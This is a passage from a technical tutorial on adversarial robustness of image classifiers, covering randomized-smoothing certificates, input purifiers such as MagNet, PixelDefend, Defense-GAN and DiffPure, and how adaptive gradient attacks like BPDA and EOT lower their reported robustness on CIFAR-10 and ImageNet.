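Suppose σ is 0.5, $p_A$ is at least 0.9 and $p_B$ is at most 0.1. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$, so $R \approx 0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$. For a CIFAR-10 image, this radius covers changing every value at once by just under 3/255.

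The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, which may be as fragile as an ordinary network. Gradient masking can't undermine the result, because the proof doesn't rely on any attack having failed.

### Why a small change cannot flip the vote

An attacker who changes a picture also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. If the change is small, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and $f$ gives the same answers wherever they overlap. The proof gives an upper bound on how many votes the winning answer can lose because of the change.

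Suppose $f$ labels 90% of the original cloud "cat". Cohen and colleagues show that the attacker gains most if the other 10% lies beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack. In a Gaussian cloud, that boundary is 1.28σ from the original picture, or 0.64 when σ is 0.5. If the attacker moves the picture 0.3 towards it, the remaining distance is 0.34, or 0.68 standard deviations, and "cat" still gets about 75% of the vote. After a move of 0.64, the picture is on the boundary and the vote is tied. In any other arrangement, "cat" keeps at least as many votes after the same move, so no change smaller than 0.64 can alter the result.

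No larger radius can be justified from these probabilities alone, because $f$ might really have such a boundary.

Random noise can protect against attacks, even though random testing rarely finds them, because the noise here is very large. At σ = 0.5, its ℓ2 length on a CIFAR-10 picture is about 27.7, or 43 times the certified radius. Most of that length is in directions unrelated to a given attack, but the noise's standard deviation along the attack's own direction is still 0.5, close to the size of the attack.

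### How many samples does a certificate need?

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. The program classifies 100 noisy copies of the picture and takes the most common label as its candidate.
2. It classifies 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how many get the candidate label. (Using the first 100 again would bias the count in the candidate's favour.)
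3. From this count, it calculates a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. It sets the upper bound on $p_B$ to one minus this figure. If the lower bound on $p_A$ is above one half, it returns the label and the radius, which simplifies to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Otherwise it abstains.

If 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get the label "cat", the lower bound is about 0.90 and the radius is 0.64, as in the example above. If there are only 1,000 copies and 903 get that label, the share is the same, but the bound drops to about 0.87 and the radius to 0.56.

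Even a unanimous vote can't certify an unlimited radius. When all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ is $0.001^{1/n}$, which approaches 1 slowly. For σ = 0.5, this gives the following limits:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

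More noise raises these limits in proportion to σ, but it also makes the object harder to recognise. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues reached 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%.

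Robust accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

### Removing the noise before classifying

An ordinary network does badly on pictures with this much noise, so $p_A$ is low and the certificates are small or missing. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy pictures. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, instead put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The system adds noise, the denoiser removes as much as it can, and the classifier labels the result. The guarantee still holds because the theorem allows any base classifier, including a denoiser combined with a classifier.

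The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added, which is much easier than finding and removing an attacker's change. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues got better results by training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's label than by training it to reproduce the original pixels. On ImageNet, the denoiser raised a standard network's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%, compared with 52% for a network trained on noisy pictures.

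Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, got much better results with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise of many different strengths. A diffusion model takes an input of the form $\sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\eta$, where η is here standard Gaussian noise and $a$ depends on the step in the model's noise schedule. They therefore chose the step at which $(1-a)/a = \sigma^2$, multiplied the noisy picture by $\sqrt{a}$, and had the model estimate the clean picture in a single pass. Diffusion models can also be used as purifiers, but that use comes without a certificate.

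The table gives the certified accuracy, in per cent, that Carlini and colleagues report. Their CIFAR-10 figures are for a classifier they also trained briefly on denoised images.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best earlier method | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49.0 | 57.0 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37.0 | 44.6 | 54.3 |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19.0 | 30.4 | 29.5 |
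| ImageNet, 3.0 | 12.0 | 23.4 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61.0 | 74.9 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43.0 | 63.4 | 65.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22.0 | 39.8 | 35.5 |

The gains are large at small radii but disappear at large ones. Carlini and colleagues claim the best ImageNet results up to a radius of 2, but their table shows an earlier method slightly ahead at both 1.5 and 2. They suspect that under heavy noise the diffusion model adds details that weren't in the original image, sometimes from a different class.

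Part of the improvement came from classifiers trained on larger datasets, but outside data wasn't essential. A network trained only on CIFAR-10, then adjusted to denoised pictures, certified 63.8% at a radius of 0.5. Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helped. At σ = 0.5, a classifier was 72.3% accurate on pictures cleaned by a standard diffusion model, and 60.1% accurate on pictures cleaned by one trained only at that noise level.

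### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly refines this method. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out that a denoiser misjudges the noise slightly, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. They use a search similar to PGD to find the noise that makes the denoised images most confusing to the classifier, then train the classifier on those images. They report the best certified accuracy to date under ℓ2 changes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

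*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level σ from image to image, because no single level does well at both small and large radii. Little noise gives high accuracy at small radii, and heavy noise makes large radii possible. Sun, Mao and Vechev prove that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant within the certified distance. A second smoothed classifier sets σ and certifies a radius within which it stays constant. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii. Compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by a relative 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75. The second classifier adds about 60% to the computation.

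Claims of a new record need checking against the best earlier results. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5, higher than every method it compares. Carlini and colleagues had already reached 48.7% and 38.1% at those radii.

### What a certificate leaves open

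Like a passed consistency test, a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, which is possible because testers know the true labels. In use, an operator who certifies a picture with a radius of 0.64 knows that any attack smaller than this left the label unchanged. A larger attack may have moved the picture to where the vote is just as stable for a wrong answer.

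The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. If the operator runs the base network once without noise to save time, it is as fragile as before.

Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. At 99.9% confidence, up to 10 in 10,000 certificates would be wrong on average. This chance comes from the defender's random samples, so it is much easier to control than the risk that someone will find a better attack. Some methods prove robustness with no such chance of error, but Sun and colleagues note that they scale poorly to large networks.

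Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet picture. The CIFAR-10 system of Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy copies a second on a data-centre GPU. At that rate, 100,000 copies take about two minutes, and certifying all 10,000 test pictures takes about two weeks. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tests a faster method on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, but sampling remains the standard approach. The baseline in *RRISE* (2026), for example, draws 500 to 10,000 noisy copies per picture.

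Predicting a label without a radius takes much less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet system took 0.15 seconds per picture, but it abstained on 12% of normal pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, which can bring the top two labels almost level in the vote, and the system then often abstains.

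### Why certificates against ℓ∞ changes weaken in larger pictures

The radius bounds the ℓ2 norm of a change. It also covers changes whose ℓ1 norm is within the same bound, because a change's ℓ1 norm is never smaller than its ℓ2 norm. But changing a single value from 0 to 1 has an ℓ2 norm of 1, which exceeds a radius of 0.64.

Changing each of an input's $d$ values by ε produces an ℓ2 change of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, so an ℓ2 radius of $R$ guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only $R/\sqrt{d}$. With $R = 0.64$, this is about 2.9/255 for a CIFAR-10 picture. For a 224×224 ImageNet picture (150,528 values), it is about 0.4/255, less than half of one brightness level.

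Covering the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. None of the methods in the table certified more than 40% of pictures even at a radius of 1. The best adversarially trained network has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, though that figure is only an upper bound. On ImageNet, the required radius would be about 12. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range.

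Changing the kind of noise doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows that the best shape of noise depends on the norm. But Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved a limit that applies to every shape in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. If noise can certify a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier, its typical size must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ for 99% of the pixels, where $d$ is the number of values in the picture. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so by this rule it needs about seven times as much noise per pixel.

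Cohen and colleagues partly answer this by noting that larger pictures can tolerate more noise. If a picture is enlarged to four times its width and height, each original pixel becomes a block of 16. Averaging a block cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large without hiding any more of the object. The ℓ2 radius and $\sqrt{d}$ then both grow by a factor of four, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. This works only if the extra pixels repeat what was already there, because averaging would destroy any new fine detail that the classifier needs.

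## How does input purification remove a perturbation?

A purifier tries to undo an attack by replacing the input with a nearby picture that looks more natural, which the classifier then labels. The smoothed classifiers in the last section also change the picture, but they add noise and take a vote over many copies. A purifier usually produces a single cleaned picture with no certificate.

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) require a purifier to leave the labels of normal pictures unchanged and to move attacked pictures close to normal ones. The same procedure has to do both because the defender can't tell in advance which pictures an attacker has altered.

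The approach assumes that attacked pictures are measurably unnatural. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) tested this on CIFAR-10 with PixelCNN, a model that estimates how probable a whole picture is. Attacks that changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 consistently lowered the estimated probability. Random noise also lowered it, but reduced the classifier's accuracy much less. So a picture can be improbable without fooling the network, and making a picture more probable may not restore the right label.

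### Compression and filtering

The simplest purifiers discard fine detail. Feature squeezing, which uses colour reduction and smoothing, acts as a purifier if the system classifies only the squeezed picture. Song and colleagues tested it this way.

JPEG compression also discards detail. It cuts a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, usually with larger steps for finer patterns. Suppose the step is 20 and an attack raises one amount from 4 to 9. Both round to 0, so compression removes the change. But if the attack raises the amount from 8 to 11, the original rounds to 0 and the attacked version to 20, so compression increases the change from 3 to 20. An attacker who knows the steps can choose changes that rounding enlarges, or change coarse patterns,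 where the steps are usually smaller.

Compression and filtering follow the same fixed rules whatever the picture shows. Later purifiers learn from data what natural pictures look like.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from an internal representation. Meng and Chen trained autoencoders only on normal pictures, expecting them to reproduce normal pictures well and attacked ones less well. MagNet processes an input $x$ as follows, where $\text{ae}(x)$ is the autoencoder's output:

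1. One detector measures the reconstruction error, $\|x - \text{ae}(x)\|$, and rejects the picture if the error is above a threshold, which Meng and Chen set on normal pictures, as in feature squeezing.
2. Another detector compares the classifier's probabilities for $x$ and $\text{ae}(x)$, and rejects the picture if they differ too much.
3. If neither detector rejects the picture, a component called the reformer replaces it with an autoencoder's output, and the classifier labels that.

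The detectors handle images far from any normal one, such as an image with no digit in it, which have no sensible nearby replacement. The reformer handles small perturbations that the detectors miss. In Meng and Chen's examples, the perturbations had no visible pattern, but what remained of them after reforming had the shape of the digit.

A purifier and a classifier together form a larger classifier, which an attacker can attack like any other. When Meng and Chen gave the attacker the autoencoder's weights, the attack fooled the reformer every time. So they trained several autoencoders at once, with a loss term that rewarded different outputs, and picked one at random to use. If the attacker can't predict which one the system will pick, and an attack on one autoencoder seldom works on another, the attacker has to find a change that fools all of them.

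### Correcting one pixel at a time

PixelDefend uses PixelCNN to repair pictures as well as to measure them. PixelCNN goes through a picture row by row and estimates the probability of each colour value from the values before it. The probability of the whole picture is the product:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

The aim is to find the most probable picture in which no value differs from the corresponding input value by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{defend}}$. An exact search would take far too long, and Song and colleagues had great difficulty with gradient methods, so PixelDefend corrects the values one by one. If a value is 120 and $\varepsilon_{\text{defend}}$ is 16, the corrected value can be anything from 104 to 136. PixelDefend chooses the most probable of these, given the values it has already corrected.

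When $\varepsilon_{\text{defend}}$ is at least as large as the attack, the procedure could return the original picture, but it isn't guaranteed to. After an attack of size 8, the result could be up to 24 away from the original. Song and colleagues chose a limit that overestimated the attack's size but still kept accuracy high on clean pictures. Athalye and colleagues later reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%, compared with the 46% its designers had claimed.

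### Searching for the closest generated picture

PixelDefend gives the classifier a corrected version of the input, whereas *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaces the input with an entirely generated picture. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which contains a generator $G$ that turns a short list of random numbers $z$ into a picture, and a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. The generator is trained to make pictures that the second network can't distinguish from real ones.

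To purify a picture $x$, Defense-GAN looks for the generated picture closest to it:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

The method searches for the generator output closest to the input, $G(z^*)$, by following the gradient for a fixed number of steps from several random starting points. The classifier then labels $G(z^*)$. If the generator can produce digits but not an attacker's pattern, the closest output should leave out the perturbation.

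The result depends on how long the search runs. The table gives accuracy on MNIST with ten starting points, for unaltered pictures and for pictures attacked with FGSM (ε = 0.3). Samangouei and colleagues computed the attack on a substitute network, so they did not take the purifier into account.

| Search steps | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.73% | 79.55% |
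| 100 | 97.28% | 89.53% |
| 400 | 98.69% | 93.32% |
| 1,600 | 99.63% | 90.81% |

A longer search kept improving the generator's copies of unaltered pictures, but on perturbed pictures the generator eventually reproduced part of the perturbation too, so stopping early is part of the defence. The number of starting points mattered even more. With 100 steps, accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 70.35% with one starting point to 99.66% with 20, because a single search often got stuck far from the best match.

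The method also depends on which images the generator can produce. A GAN may learn only part of the variety in its training data, a fault known as mode collapse. If it never learned to generate an open-topped 4, the closest image it can produce might be a 9.

### Moving towards lower energy

An energy-based model gives every picture a number called its energy, which is low for natural pictures. It treats the probability of a picture as proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$. The purifier starts at the input and repeats a small step, known as Langevin sampling:

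$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\lambda}{2}\nabla E(x_k) + \sqrt{\lambda}\,z_k$$

Here λ is the step size and $z_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient term moves the picture towards lower energy, while the noise helps it escape from shallow local minima. Much of the perturbation remains after too few steps, but too many can turn the picture into a different one, because no term in the formula keeps it close to the input.

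Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, tried adding a term that pulls the picture back towards the input. The pull was very weak at the best setting they found, perhaps because the input is the attacked picture rather than the original.

### Adding noise and removing it again

The main method of Nie and colleagues, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model. It first adds a chosen amount of noise to the attacked picture in a single calculation:

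$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{a}\,x_{\text{adv}} + \sqrt{1-a}\,\eta, \qquad a = \prod_{i=1}^{t^*}(1-\beta_i)$$

The noise η is standard Gaussian, $\beta_i$ is the variance of the noise that step $i$ adds, and $t^*$ is the number of steps' worth of noise. DiffPure then removes the noise gradually, with one small step for each $t$ from $t^*$ down to 1:

$$x_{t-1} = x_t + \frac{\beta_t}{2}\big(x_t + 2s_\theta(x_t,t)\big) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,z$$

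The term $s_\theta$ is the score, the direction in which a picture with this much noise becomes more probable. The diffusion model computes the score from its estimate of the noise. Moving in that direction removes noise, the $x_t$ in the bracket reverses the forward process's slight shrinking of the picture, and $z$ adds a little fresh noise. After the last step, an ordinary classifier labels the picture.

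Langevin sampling uses a score meant for clean pictures at every step, whereas DiffPure uses one suited to each noise level. Nie and colleagues think this difference is why DiffPure did better. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell by over 30 percentage points when they replaced DiffPure's reverse process with Langevin sampling, or left out the fresh noise. But randomness can also make an attack fail without removing the fragile regions, so this comparison doesn't prove that the fresh noise cleans pictures better.

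Their theoretical argument concerns two collections of pictures, clean ones and attacked ones. Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the distributions of the two collections after noise has reached level $t$. Nie and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{d}{dt}D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) = -\frac{\beta(t)}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big\|\nabla\log p_t - \nabla\log q_t\big\|^2 \le 0$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β(t) is the continuous version of the noise schedule. The right-hand side is never positive, so the divergence shrinks until the two distributions match. Adding the same kind of noise to both collections therefore makes them harder to tell apart. If the noisy collections were identical, the reverse process would turn both into the same mix of natural pictures.

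This explains why purification might work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the divergence is small at any practical noise level. It also compares whole collections of pictures, not individual ones. If an attack turned every cat into a dog and every dog into an equally natural cat, a balanced collection could keep the same distribution even though every label was wrong.

### How much noise should the purifier add?

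With too little noise, the perturbation survives. With too much, the diffusion model has to invent most of the picture, and it may invent a different object. Nie and colleagues prove a limit on how far the purified picture can end up from the original:

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma C_s$$

Here δ is the perturbation, γ is half the total of β up to $t^*$, and $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ are constants that don't depend on $t^*$. The last two terms represent the damage to the picture and grow with the noise. The first term stays the same, so the limit is lowest when the purifier adds no noise, and a developer can't use it to choose how much noise to add.

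The amount of noise therefore has to be chosen by experiment. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied the noise on CIFAR-10 from 30 to 300 steps, which raised its total variance from 0.012 to 0.606. Accuracy on clean images fell throughout that range. Nie and colleagues found that robust accuracy first rose with the noise and then fell. On CIFAR-10 they used 100 of 1,000 steps against ℓ∞ attacks, with a clean accuracy of 89.02%, and 75 steps against ℓ2 attacks, with a clean accuracy of 91.03%. On ImageNet they used 150 steps.

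Some later methods, such as GDMP and MimicDiffusion, steer the reverse process to keep more of the image (*Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, 2024). Others choose the noise separately for each input. For example, sample-specific noise injection estimates a suitable noise level from the size of the score (*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, 2026).

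### Why a small perturbation can survive large noise

The standard schedule raises β evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. At $t^* = 100$, $a$ is about 0.897, so the forward process multiplies the picture by $\sqrt{0.897} \approx 0.947$ and adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.103} \approx 0.32$.

These models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1. That range is twice as wide as 0 to 1, so a perturbation of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or about 0.063. The forward process then shrinks it to 0.059. The noise at any pixel is typically more than five times as large as the perturbation.

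Across the whole picture, the comparison comes out the other way. If the attack changes all 3,072 values by the full budget, its total length after shrinking is

$$0.059 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 3.3$$

The noise is longer overall, at about 18. But as in randomized smoothing, its standard deviation along the attack's direction is only 0.32, so the attack is about ten standard deviations long. In the earlier example of a linear score with weights of ±0.01, the attack would still move the score by about 0.91, while the noise would typically move it by 0.09.

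The noise hides the perturbation at each pixel but doesn't erase it. Whether the perturbation survives depends largely on the denoising. A pattern unlike anything in real pictures should be removed along with the noise, but the diffusion model may keep one that resembles real image content. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that attacks exploit brittle features of real pictures, a model trained on such pictures would plausibly keep those features.

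Denoising removes most perturbations that an attacker chose without accounting for the denoiser. AutoAttack, run against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, reduced its accuracy to 0%. With DiffPure in front, the classifier scored 89.58% on the same attacked images, about the same as on clean ones. An attacker who knows about the purifier can instead search for perturbations that survive it.

The calculation also shows that DiffPure is far from certifiably robust to this attack. Even if all 100,000 copies of an image with this level of noise received the same label, the certified ℓ2 radius would be only about 0.65 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, while the attack's perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74.

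### What does a changed label mean?

A purifier can also help a tester find fragile inputs. The tester classifies each picture before and after purification and looks for labels that change. If a person sees the same object in both versions and one label is right, the version with the wrong label lies in a fragile region.

MagNet's second detector uses this comparison. It measures the difference between the two sets of class probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

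$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

This runs from 0 for identical outputs to about 0.69 for complete disagreement. If the classifier gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 before purification, and 0.2 and 0.8 afterwards, the divergence is about 0.28. Meng and Chen found this detector more sensitive to strong attacks than the reconstruction error, because the classifier's output can change a lot even when the autoencoder has hardly changed the picture. (Very confident outputs can hide the difference, so they divided the class scores by a constant before computing the probabilities.)

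A label can also change because the purifier damaged the picture, for example by smoothing away the antlers that distinguish a deer from a horse. Suppose a classifier has 94.78% clean accuracy on its own, like the ordinary network in the first section, and 89.02% with DiffPure. Purification then turned a right answer into a wrong one for at least 576 of the 10,000 unattacked test pictures.

The most direct way to tell the two cases apart is to look at the purified picture. The tester can also vary the noise level. A label that changes at a very low level suggests a fragile input, because so little noise removes hardly any content. If it changes only at high levels, the change is more likely to reflect damage. With a random purifier such as DiffPure, the tester can also repeat the run, and a label that varies between runs suggests that the picture is close to a decision boundary.

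An unchanged label doesn't show that a picture is safe, because the perturbation may have survived purification.

### Running cost and appeal

Purification shifts the extra computation for defence from training to use. An autoencoder adds one pass through a network. PixelDefend computes probabilities separately for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. Defense-GAN took about 0.17 seconds per small greyscale picture with 50 search steps and ten starting points, and the time grows with the number of steps.

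DiffPure is much slower. On a data-centre GPU, Nie and colleagues needed 0.055 seconds to classify a CIFAR-10 picture without purification and 10.56 seconds with it, about 190 times as long. An ImageNet picture took 17.14 seconds instead of 0.062. They concluded that the method was too slow for real-time use. Taking fewer, larger denoising steps reduces the time, and Lee and Kim used only five in their tests of different noise levels.

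A developer can add a purifier without retraining the classifier, and one purifier can protect several classifiers that handle the same kind of picture. Training the purifier usually requires only normal pictures, so the developer doesn't have to choose an attack in advance, which adversarial training requires. The developer can also put a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier.

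Both advantages have limits. Samangouei and colleagues expected a classifier trained on original pictures to work about as well with Defense-GAN as one trained on the generator's copies. But on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, training on the copies raised accuracy on unaltered inputs from 83.73% to 91.45% (200 search steps, ten starting points). The developer also has to choose a noise level or a limit on the correction, and the best choice depends on the attack. Lee and Kim point out that this choice can't be properly validated when the purifier's training includes no adversarial examples.

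## How much of the robustness claimed for purification survives stronger tests?

Attacking a purifier and its classifier together requires the gradient of the whole chain. That gradient is hard to compute, and several purifiers have looked robust mainly because testers used a poor one. The best-studied case is DiffPure, the diffusion purifier of Nie and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they reported a robust accuracy of 70.64%. Later tests mostly measured between 43% and 48%, and much less if the attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly.

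### Why the gradient is hard to get

Some purifiers contain steps with no useful gradient. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded number as it was. The gradient is then zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's answer in 2018 was Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real purifier $g$ on the picture, but replaces it with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. The simplest stand-in returns its input unchanged, which gives

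$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_u L(f(u), y)\,\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Athalye and colleagues broke PixelDefend with BPDA, which computes the classifier's gradient at the purified picture and applies the resulting step to the unpurified one. Suppose a purifier rounds every value to one decimal place, and one pixel is 0.43. The classifier receives 0.4, and its gradient there is positive, so BPDA raises the pixel to 0.44. The classifier still receives 0.4, so the next step raises the pixel again. Once the pixel passes 0.45, the classifier receives 0.5. That change of 0.1 is more than three times the usual budget of 8/255.

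Randomness is another obstacle. DiffPure draws new noise each time, so the gradient from one run may point in a direction that doesn't help on the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over $N$ runs:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(T(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(f(T_n(x)), y)$$

Here $T$ is the random purifier and $T_n$ is its $n$th run. With 20 runs, the random error in the average is about 4.5 times smaller than with one. But an attack with 100 steps then has to run 2,000 purifications for each picture and compute a gradient through each one.

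Each of those gradients passes through every denoising step, and standard software keeps every step's intermediate results in memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, tried this on an energy-based purifier that takes 1,500 steps. Memory use grew in proportion to the number of steps, and the GPU ran out of memory after about 150.

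Nie and colleagues avoided the memory limit with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process and computes the gradient by solving another equation. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim used a shortened purifier as a surrogate. It removes the same total noise in fewer steps, so ordinary gradient computation fits in memory.

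Du and colleagues used checkpointing, which gives the exact gradient of the full purifier:

1. The program runs the purifier and saves only the picture and the random noise at each step.
2. It goes back to the last step, recomputes it from the saved picture, and finds the gradient for that step alone.
3. It combines this with the gradient from the later steps, frees the memory and moves to the step before.

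GPU memory use then stays constant however many steps there are, although the computation takes about twice as long.

### DiffPure under better gradients

The table compares tests of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. One is from *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024), which also computed exact gradients. APGD is the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack.

| Test | Attack | Gradient | Pictures | Purifications of each attacked picture | Robust accuracy |
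|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 512 | 1 | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, 200 steps | Surrogate | 512 | Mean of five test runs | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 10 steps | Exact | 256 | 1 | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues | APGD with EOT, 100 steps | Exact | 510 | 1 | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | APGD with EOT, 100 steps | Exact | 510 | 50 | 42.75% |

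The rows differ in several ways at once, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of any single change. Lee and Kim, however, kept the attack the same and changed only the gradient. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the surrogate, so more than a third of the accuracy measured with the adjoint method was due to a poor gradient.

Switching from the surrogate to exact gradients seems to matter much less. With about 500 pictures, sampling error alone is roughly four percentage points either way, so 46.84% and 42.75% are barely distinguishable. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% from a further re-test.

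Measured robustness also depends on the attack. With surrogate gradients, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, nearly 17 points more than PGD with EOT did. AutoAttack is the standard test for adversarially trained networks, but a good score under it is weaker evidence of robustness when the defense is a random purifier.

BPDA was the weakest attack. Lee and Kim measured 81.45% accuracy under it, and Du and colleagues measured 86.08% with 50 purifications. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing images before and after purification. Filters and JPEG compression return something close to their input, so treating the output as identical to the input gives a usable gradient. But diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to unattacked images. Before Lee and Kim's study, many designers had treated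 BPDA as the strongest adaptive attack on diffusion purifiers.

Other purifiers lost even more than DiffPure. GDMP, which steers the denoising towards the input picture, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under an attack with surrogate gradients. DISCO, which isn't based on diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero. Lee and Kim also added SODEF, another non-diffusion defence, to a classifier with 53.69% robust accuracy. SODEF seemed to raise this to 57.76% under an attack with adjoint gradients, but with full gradients the figure was 49.28%, lower than without the defence.

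Du and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 35.29% for a purifier that uses a discrete diffusion model, which has a fixed number of noise levels, and 6.08% for an energy-based one. They used the same attack, 510 pictures and 50 purifications as in the last row of the table. An earlier evaluation with BPDA had given the energy-based purifier 54.90%. Du and colleagues had to retrain it with smoother units before their test, so the 54.90% and 6.08% are for slightly different systems. But BPDA still gave 49.80% on the retrained version, so the change of attack explains nearly all of the drop.

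The purifier's training data also affects robustness. When Du and colleagues trained the discrete diffusion model on food photographs instead of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD was 7.65%. With a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, it was 37.89%, about the same as with CIFAR-10 alone.

DiffPure also did worse on ImageNet than first reported. With perturbations of up to 4/255, its designers measured robust accuracy of 40.93% with one classifier and 44.39% with another. Du and colleagues measured 22% and 34%, although they used only 100 images.

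DiffPure's originally reported robust accuracy of 70.64% was almost level with the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, but in later tests it was roughly 30 points behind that network. This is close to the 44.37% that plain adversarial training gave a small network, though DiffPure has higher clean accuracy, at 89% against 84.32%. DiffPure still gives an ordinary classifier a real gain in robust accuracy, since such a classifier has almost none without a defense.

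### How many attempts does the attacker get?

A random purifier may lead to the right label on one submission of an attacked picture and the wrong label on the next. Suppose each purification independently has a 20% chance of ending in a wrong label. A test that purifies such pictures once reports 80% accuracy. But an attacker who submits one of them ten times gets at least one wrong label with probability

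$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

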